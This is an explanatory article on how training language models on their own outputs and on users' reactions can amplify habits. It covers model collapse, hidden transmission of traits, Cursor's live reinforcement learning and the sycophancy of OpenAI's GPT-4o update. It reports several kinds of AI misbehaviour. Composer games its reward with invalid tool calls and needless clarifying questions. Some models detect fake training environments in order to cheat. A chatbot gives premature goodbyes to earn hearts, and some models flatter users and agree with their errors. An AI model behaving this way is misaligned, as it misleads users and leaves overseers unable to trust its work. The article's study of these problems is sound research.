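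| Measure | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled female, in activities that mostly show women | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Toxic continuations, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Toxic continuations, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Quotation marks per continuation, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Quotation marks per continuation, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

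Feedback exaggerated whatever the first model already did. For activities that mostly showed men, the labels became more male. Toxicity under beam search fell because the first model was less toxic than its training data. The gender result was predictable from the first round, because with a δ of 20 points the bias can reach 100% even when people supply half of the new labels. Under beam search, quotation marks increased by more than the formula allows, which is possible because beam search doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

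Assistants usually sample their answers, which should help keep the loop stable. But reinforcement learning deliberately shifts a model's outputs away from the text it first learned from. The Nerdy reward, for example, made the model mention goblins more often. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that every output is equally likely to enter the next dataset. In practice, developers and users choose which outputs to keep, and their choices can amplify a habit even when the model's samples match its training data.

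### Model collapse

Reuse also introduces errors by chance. If a model gives a piece of baking advice in 1% of its answers, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 answers won't contain it. A successor trained only on a sample without the advice couldn't recover it.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues called the long-run result *model collapse*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about 14th-century architecture produced a list of types of jackrabbit, according to the Science News article *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. When the researchers kept some of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

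Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't usually throw away their old data. If they add synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it, the error stays bounded.

Suppose, for example, that a model learns only the average length of an answer, and every new batch is as large as the original dataset. If each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, the chance errors add up, and after ten rounds their variance is 11 times that of the first model. If the developer keeps all the data and trains each model on it, the first batch of outputs makes up half of the dataset when it is added, the second a third, and so on. The variances these batches add are therefore divided by 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the total stays below 1.65 times the first model's.

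Suppose that training also makes every model write ten words more than the average in its data. Unlike chance errors, this bias goes in the same direction every round.

| Training data | Variance from chance after 10 and 100 rounds (first model = 1) | Words added to the data's average after 10 and 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only | 11 and 101 | 100 and 1,000 |
| Original data and all outputs so far | 1.6 and 1.6 | 20 and 42 |
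| The same, but people write half of each new batch | 0.3 and 0.06 | 7 and 9 |

Keeping the original data controls the chance errors, but the steady push still accumulates, slowly and without limit. Adding fresh human text limits the total shift to ten words, as Taori and Hashimoto's formula predicts. A habit that a reward renews in every generation, as may have happened with the goblins, is a steady push of this kind, so keeping the original data wouldn't be enough to contain it.

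Part of the remaining dispute is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions, which range from any increase in error to a rapid and critical decline. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when the error is much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. The second row of the table shows a collapse by that standard, because after ten rounds the variance is 17 times what 11 batches of human text would have produced, but not by a definition that requires performance to keep getting worse.

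Researchers agree more about the mathematics. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and as avoidable with enough real data. The amount needed depends on the setting. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a threshold for the ratio of human to synthetic data. Neither result establishes what share the developer of a commercial assistant should use. Shumailov told Science News that large companies check for this kind of drift, so their users are unlikely to see a collapse. People who train smaller models on their own are more at risk.

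### Whether filtering removes a habit

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data* that a habit can pass between models even through data that never mention it. For example, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. They call this *subliminal learning*. Filtering out creature words, as OpenAI did, may therefore miss some of the data that carry a habit.

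Habits can also pass between models through ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that was told to love a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference transferred even when the text contradicted it.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an owl preference through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each generation wrote number sequences, a filter discarded any that contained letters, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the rest. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals, its student in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned them. The tenth generation didn't mention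 owls when the usual system prompt was removed, although measurements of its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. A developer who tested it only without that prompt would have missed the habit.

It is uncertain whether this matters for commercial training. The effect mostly requires a teacher and student that start from the same or a very similar model, and the traits studied so far are simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief et al., 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when training updated all the weights. But it also appeared in models fine-tuned through a public service run by OpenAI, which doesn't disclose the method.

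The owl preference faded because nothing renewed it after the first generation. But goblins became more common from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which suggests that the reward was still in effect or that the reused examples contained unusually many of them. With the reward gone and the examples filtered, any traces the filter missed should fade in later models.

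## Training on live user reactions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains some of its models on users' reactions every few hours. Retraining this often lets Cursor use feedback on the model people are using now, but it also rewards any behaviour that exploits gaps in the rules for scoring reactions.

### What users' reactions reveal

Few users click a rating button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages in Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart. Users' subsequent behavior reveals much more. ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team lists several signals: whether users accept an edit, whether the code is still there later, whether they switch to another model, and whether they abandon the product.

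In a chat, a user's next message often contains their reaction to the assistant's last response. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again with a correction or more detail, while only 1.3% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were such retries.

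An accepted edit is easy to score, but a user's follow-up message is harder because a person or system has to infer what it implies about the previous answer.

### When Cursor Tab should stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, the model can show a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so poor suggestions interrupt a lot of people. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their approach with a simple reward: +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

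0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25 and showing nothing gets 0, then showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better. A developer can set any other threshold c by giving 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

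In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, filtered its suggestions with a separate small model. This model used 11 inputs to score each suggestion, and Copilot hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trains the model that writes the suggestions to also decide when to suggest nothing, so that decision can use everything the model has computed about the code.

Users can accept only the suggestions they see. If Tab wrongly stops making suggestions in some kind of file, it also stops collecting the acceptances that would correct the mistake, except when random sampling happens to produce a suggestion. The model then produces data that contain no evidence against it, as at the stable points in performative prediction.

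### Why old clicks mislead

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient*, a method that makes an action more probable if it earned a high reward and less probable if it earned a low one:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the suggestion's log-probability)

The average on the right must be taken over suggestions from the policy being trained. Suppose two suggestions, X and Y, fit the same line of code. Users accept X 45% of the time and Y 55% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.20 and 0.30. The old policy offered X 80% of the time, and the updated policy offers X and Y equally often.

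| Data | Reward credited to X | Reward credited to Y | Next update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the updated policy | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | Y |
| From the old policy | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 | X |

The old data favour the worse suggestion because they contain more examples of it. A developer can correct this by weighting each old record by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but the weights vary widely when the two policies differ a lot.

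Cursor sends the updated model to users and collects new reactions. In 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both models received the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

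### Composer and its two loopholes

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs, reading files, editing them and running commands until the task is complete. Most of its training happens before users see it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, where the model works in a realistic codebase with the same tools as the real product. Composer 2 scores 61.3 on CursorBench, the company's own test, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the open model it started from.

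Simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the programmer using it, so Cursor also trains its model on live user sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

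Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, users who used to send 100 dissatisfied follow-ups would now send about 97. Cursor doesn't publish sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward encourages, so the gains show that training increased the rewarded behavior but don't establish that the code was better.

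Outside tests don't isolate the effect of live training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports measurements by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Composer 2.5 took 6.7 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.8, at a medium reasoning setting, took 8.8. But Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. An outsider would need to compare the same model with and without live training.

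Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are commands such as reading a file. Cursor reported that it originally discarded every training example with an invalid call, and that Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success is then worth −0.6 on average, whereas a discarded example has no effect on the update, the same as a reward of zero. Training would make genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and invalid calls could become more likely as a result. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

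Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Asking a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Composer's editing rate began to fall steeply, which Cursor noticed through its monitoring, and it changed the reward.

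Both loopholes let Composer avoid a likely negative reward, as Tab could by making no suggestion. Cursor had deliberately set Tab's reward for making no suggestion at zero, whereas Composer's loopholes came from rules written for other purposes.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but live users will notice when their work isn't done. They see each attempted hack as a "bug report" that helps them fix the training system.

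Cheating in simulations is a problem. Some of Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks require it to rebuild a deleted feature until the software passes its tests, and Cursor says that large-scale training on synthetic tasks can lead to unexpected reward hacking. Federico Cassano of Cursor adds, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Training on live sessions removes this difference between the training environment and real use.

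The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) provides some further support from a video recommender. It compares training on viewers' actual responses with training on a reward model's predictions. In a live test, training on actual responses raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. This advantage is small, and watch time is itself a user reaction, so the test would miss any fault that viewers didn't react to.

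Cursor's argument works only for faults that users can see. Each of Composer's clarifying questions may have looked sensible to the person who received it, and Cursor found the problem in its overall statistics. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, too early to reflect a security hole that someone exploits months later. Until then, the faulty edit counts as one that lasted. Bai and colleagues' paid raters similarly missed a fault when they preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

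Users may also reward a flawed model. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. They added its score to their existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
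|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye to users who hadn't finished, and repeated it turn after turn. It still received the most hearts. Its more cheerful tone probably explains most of the increase, so this doesn't show that users liked the goodbyes. But the researchers couldn't detect the problem from the number of hearts, and had to read answers and count words to find it.

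These versions trained against a reward model built from past heart reactions. Training on live reactions might have corrected the goodbyes if users had stopped rewarding them. It would have more trouble correcting false answers that users believe. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because people seldom give a heart to an assistant that refuses their request. GPT-4o's flattery raises the same concern about thumbs-up ratings.

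### Learning from what users say next

Researchers can learn what was right or wrong with a response from a reply such as "I wanted a way to test the dough, not a list of causes," which they can't learn from a heart or a rejected edit. They have tried to train on this information directly.

Jin and colleagues turn the follow-up into preference data. When a user asks for a change, the model rewrites its earlier answer, and they train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt also includes a summary of the user's past conversations, so the model learns to adapt to different people. For requests without a follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the same summary picks the best and the worst.

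They used WildChat to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. OpenAI's o3 model then compared its answers with the ones ChatGPT had originally given:

| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without seeing the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% |
| Answers ranked using the summary of the user | 51.3% |

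About 70% of the improvement from rewriting appeared even when the model wasn't given the user's follow-ups, so the follow-ups added only about 6 points. Without a reward model to discard poor rewrites, the gain was 2.5 points. Ten human judges also preferred both versions trained on user data to the original Llama, in 73% and 74% of comparisons.

Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so users' complaints in the conversations referred to answers Llama hadn't written. The set of conversations was also fixed, so the new model never learned from reactions to its own changes. They expect larger gains from a live loop, but their experiment doesn't test that.

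They also tried more precise feedback, in which simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the rewrite and the reward model. They use *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to match what it would have done with extra information. Here the extra information is the user's next message. The model calculates how probable each token of its old answer was, and then calculates this again with the follow-up added to the prompt. The difference gives a score for each token:

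score = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats the instruction. With this complaint in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES". If the comma's probability fell from 60% to 6%, its score would be −2.3. Unrelated follow-ups have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then for the answer to 27 × 4, the email's scores stayed close to zero.

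The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding prompts. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval gain was 1.4 points instead of 2.6 when it was trained on randomly chosen conversations. These conversations again contained other models' answers, so the results provide little evidence about a loop in which a model repeatedly learns from reactions to its own answers.

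The method can change a model quickly. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this speed to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method doesn't distinguish honest from hostile feedback.

Even well-meant feedback can make a model less safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that repeated self-distillation weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests, even though simulated users had praised those refusals.

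### The case for never finishing

Composer's five-hour cycle comes close to what Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) recommend in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual*. They argue that a system should keep learning after release if it still receives a reward signal and its task is too large for it to have found the best policy in advance. A program that has solved checkers doesn't need to keep learning, but an assistant's situation keeps changing. Its actions affect its users, the world changes independently, developers revise their goals, and people bring requests unlike any in its training. A frozen model can't adapt to these changes until someone retrains it.

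Their case studies include Cursor Tab, for which they rely on Cursor's own figures, and the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft let the system that assigns drivers to riders keep learning from the results. Each assignment moves a driver across the city, which changes which assignments are possible next. After extensive experiments to check that the new system was safe, Lyft credited it with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

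A completed ride is a more reliable sign of success than a user's reaction to an answer. Behdin and colleagues assume a useful reward signal, but for assistants the quality of that signal is the main difficulty. Continual learning may also just follow changes that the system itself caused in its users, as retraining follows users' taste in the warmth example.

Continual learning also leaves less time for checks. If Cursor released a version every five hours, 33 newer versions would come out during a week-long trial of one version. The company relies on automated tests instead, which suit code because a program can often check whether code works. Similar tests for bad personal advice are harder to build.

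### Simulated users

Developers can have another model play the user, which gives them immediate feedback on any version of an assistant without exposing customers to bad answers. But the simulated user may not behave like a real person, and training with one that is easy to manipulate can teach the assistant to manipulate.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a milder side effect. Beam is a large open-weight model for coding, reasoning and other multi-step work. Some of its training data came from tasks, such as customer service, in which a simulated user sometimes left out necessary information at the start and the model had to ask for it. After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

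Reflection added two automated graders to its reward for helpfulness. One penalizes unnecessary content, including needless follow-up questions. The other penalizes withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification when the request is clear. The company set the strength of each penalty based on how often the grader's flags matched human labels. It says the penalties reduced these questions, but gives no figures.

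Beam and Composer developed similar habits of asking questions, but for different reasons. Composer's questions avoided a penalty. Asking questions was correct in Beam's simulated tasks, and the habit then spread to conversations where they weren't needed.

Besides using simulation, Reflection collected human ratings every two weeks and used them to recalibrate its automated judges. Each round covered the latest versions' answers to 200–300 prompts, with five people rating each pair. For early versions, the best predictor of people's overall preference was whether an answer covered the whole request. For later versions, coverage mattered less and keeping to the point mattered more. A judge calibrated only on the early ratings would have put too much weight on coverage when judging later versions.

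### Whose reactions count

People who use the product often and react to it have the most influence on live training. Users of Meta's chatbot gave heart reactions most often in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Training on these reactions made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

When Jin and colleagues inferred the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations, 84.5% appeared to prefer a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% a casual, humorous one. WildChat and Meta's chatbot have different users, so these findings don't contradict each other. But they show how a developer could move an assistant's tone away from what most people want if the satisfied majority rarely gives feedback. Jin and colleagues also found that training on conversations from 1,268 people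 produced better results than training on the same amount of data from ten.

Users who leave an assistant stop supplying reactions to train on. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in each of two groups. Its answers satisfy 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and each month 95% of A's members stay but only 85% of B's. After six months, 735 members of A and 377 of B remain. Average satisfaction has risen from 70% to 73%, although the assistant hasn't improved. If the remaining users are equally active, only a third of the new training data comes from group B. A new A/B test wouldn't reveal the loss, because the people who left wouldn't be in it.

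Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied how such a decline might affect later models. They didn't observe real users leaving. Instead, they reduced one group's share of the prompts by a set amount in each round. In one experiment, models wrote continuations of news articles, starting with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles. The left-leaning share then shrank, and each new model trained on its predecessor's continuations. The researchers measured how often the models' continuations of a balanced set of articles leaned right. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

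| Training text in each round | At the start | After three rounds, continuing from the latest model | After three rounds, restarting from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles, with a shrinking left-leaning share | 56% | 60% | 61% |
| The model's continuations, with the same shrinking share | 56% | 71% | 65% |

When the model trained on human articles, the right-leaning share rose by only four or five percentage points. It rose much further when the model trained on its own text, especially when each round continued from the latest model. In that setting, the shift was also faster than in a loop that kept reusing the same prompts. When each round restarted from the base model, the decline in participation made little difference.

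In a separate experiment, the groups were easy and hard maths problems, and the share of hard problems fell over time. The accuracy gap between the groups narrowed, but only as overall accuracy declined. A developer who monitored only the gap could therefore mistake a general loss of ability for fairer treatment.

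## Whether user approval teaches assistants to agree

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users or praised them when they needed correction. The company had just begun to reward the model for users' thumbs-up clicks, which suggests that user approval teaches assistants to agree. Later research supports parts of that explanation but has also found sycophancy in models before any preference training.

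### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new version flattered people, and it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

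The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a different use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

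A click reward that is harmless at a low weight can become harmful at a higher one. In an invented example, the primary reward gives a correction 1 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the click reward gives the correction 0.4 and the flattering answer 1. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the correction scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.68. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70.

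The results of OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". User approval may therefore have influenced the update both as a reward in training and as a reason to release it.

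In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight, planned an optional early-access phase, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI did not report training a version without the click reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy.

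### The argument in four premises

The general argument that approval causes sycophancy covers more than this one update. It has four premises:

1. People prefer agreement even when they are wrong.
2. Reward models learn this preference.
3. Optimizing a policy against the reward makes agreement more common.
4. After deployment, the more agreeable assistant collects approval that trains its successor to agree even more.

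Evidence for one premise is often weak evidence for the others. For instance, evidence that raters prefer agreement doesn't establish that models learned to agree from raters.

### What people prefer when they are wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's views. A formula based on these features predicted raters' choices 71% of the time. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

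A preference for answers that match users' views may be harmless, since users are often right. To test cases where the user is wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers, who had no internet access, usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's mistake, and people who hold the misconception themselves may be less likely to choose the correction.

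In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Each participant used only one chatbot, so their ratings resemble thumbs-up clicks more than side-by-side comparisons.

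Nobody had checked who was at fault in these conflicts. But the difference in rated quality was also 9% in an experiment in which 804 people read scenarios about invented users. The scenarios were based on Reddit posts whose writers the site's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

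The largest study of existing preference data gives a more mixed picture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, analysed three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, the data from Bai and colleagues, in which crowd workers played the part of users.
- Chatbot Arena, a platform where real users compare two models' answers.
- Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. Its designers wanted to study diverse values.

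An AI grader first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the researchers' labels about 92% of the time. The "gap" in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

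| Dataset | Gap overall | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, and note that much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Among pairs that differed, people picked the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Even a weak preference can matter, though. In the earlier example of two writing styles, a 55% preference almost eliminated one of them after 40 rounds.

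The last column is the most relevant to sycophancy. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed them, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't. High stakes also had no consistent effect. The gap was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 points) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). So whether people prefer agreement when they are wrong depends on who is judging, what they are judging and their instructions.

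One possible reason is that people rate answers to their own questions differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. Both Chatbot Arena votes and thumbs-up clicks come from the person who wrote the prompt. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

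People may also be rewarding warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT*'s validation score counts any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. A user who likes having their frustration acknowledged may still want to be corrected.

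### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons. It scored a convincing endorsement of a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but the endorsement still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure probably reflects higher scores for detail as well as for agreement, since those corrections explained nothing.

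In a further test, a model told to be sycophantic generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and Claude 2's reward model picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth picking from the same answers would have chosen a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time, so the reward model often picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

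Shapira and colleagues measured the same bias in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of these prompts, the endorsements had a higher average reward. Corrections scored higher on the rest, so these reward models didn't favour agreement in general.

A reward model can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to correct a user. Nine lose to agreement 60% of the time, while the tenth is so clear that it wins 98% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But Bradley–Terry rewards depend on the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale a 98% win rate is nearly ten times as far from even odds as a 60% win rate. The corrections therefore have a slightly higher average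 reward than agreement.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for RLHF to increase agreement, assuming that training finds the optimal policy. If p is the share of answers that originally agreed with the user's false belief, the share changes by

p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

Each M is an average of exp(reward/β), the factor by which RLHF reweights each answer. M_agree averages over answers that agree with the false belief, M_correct over answers that correct it, and the remaining M over all answers. Agreement increases when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If the original model almost never agreed with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the change is usually small.

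With a strong KL penalty (a high β), whether training makes a model agree more or less often depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the direction instead. Suppose a user wrongly blames a dense loaf on bad flour, and the model agrees 20% of the time before training. Every correction has a reward of 0.8. Of the agreeing answers, 90% have a reward of 0.5, and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, have a reward of 2. Agreement has a lower average reward (0.65) than correction, so a strong penalty makes agreement less common, but with a weak enough penalty the persuasive answers can make it more common.

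| β | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 91% |

A developer who checked only the average rewards, or trained only lightly, would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues divided prompts into those where agreement had a higher average reward than correction and those where correction had the higher reward. They then sampled answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, agreement rose for the first set of prompts and fell for the second. This shows that a reward bias measured on one model's answers can predict whether selecting another model's answers by reward will increase or reduce agreement. But the result follows partly from the method, because rewards determined both how the prompts were grouped and which answers were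 kept.

An RLHF-trained model in the same study also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its SFT predecessor. The researchers derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent such an increase, but didn't train a model with it.

Under the theory, optimization can either reduce or increase sycophancy, and earlier results included both. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes, and its feedback became more biased towards arguments users liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began.

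### Sycophancy at each stage of training

If approval is the main cause, sycophancy should rise mostly during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three tests of sycophancy, and these are the averages across the models:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
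|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
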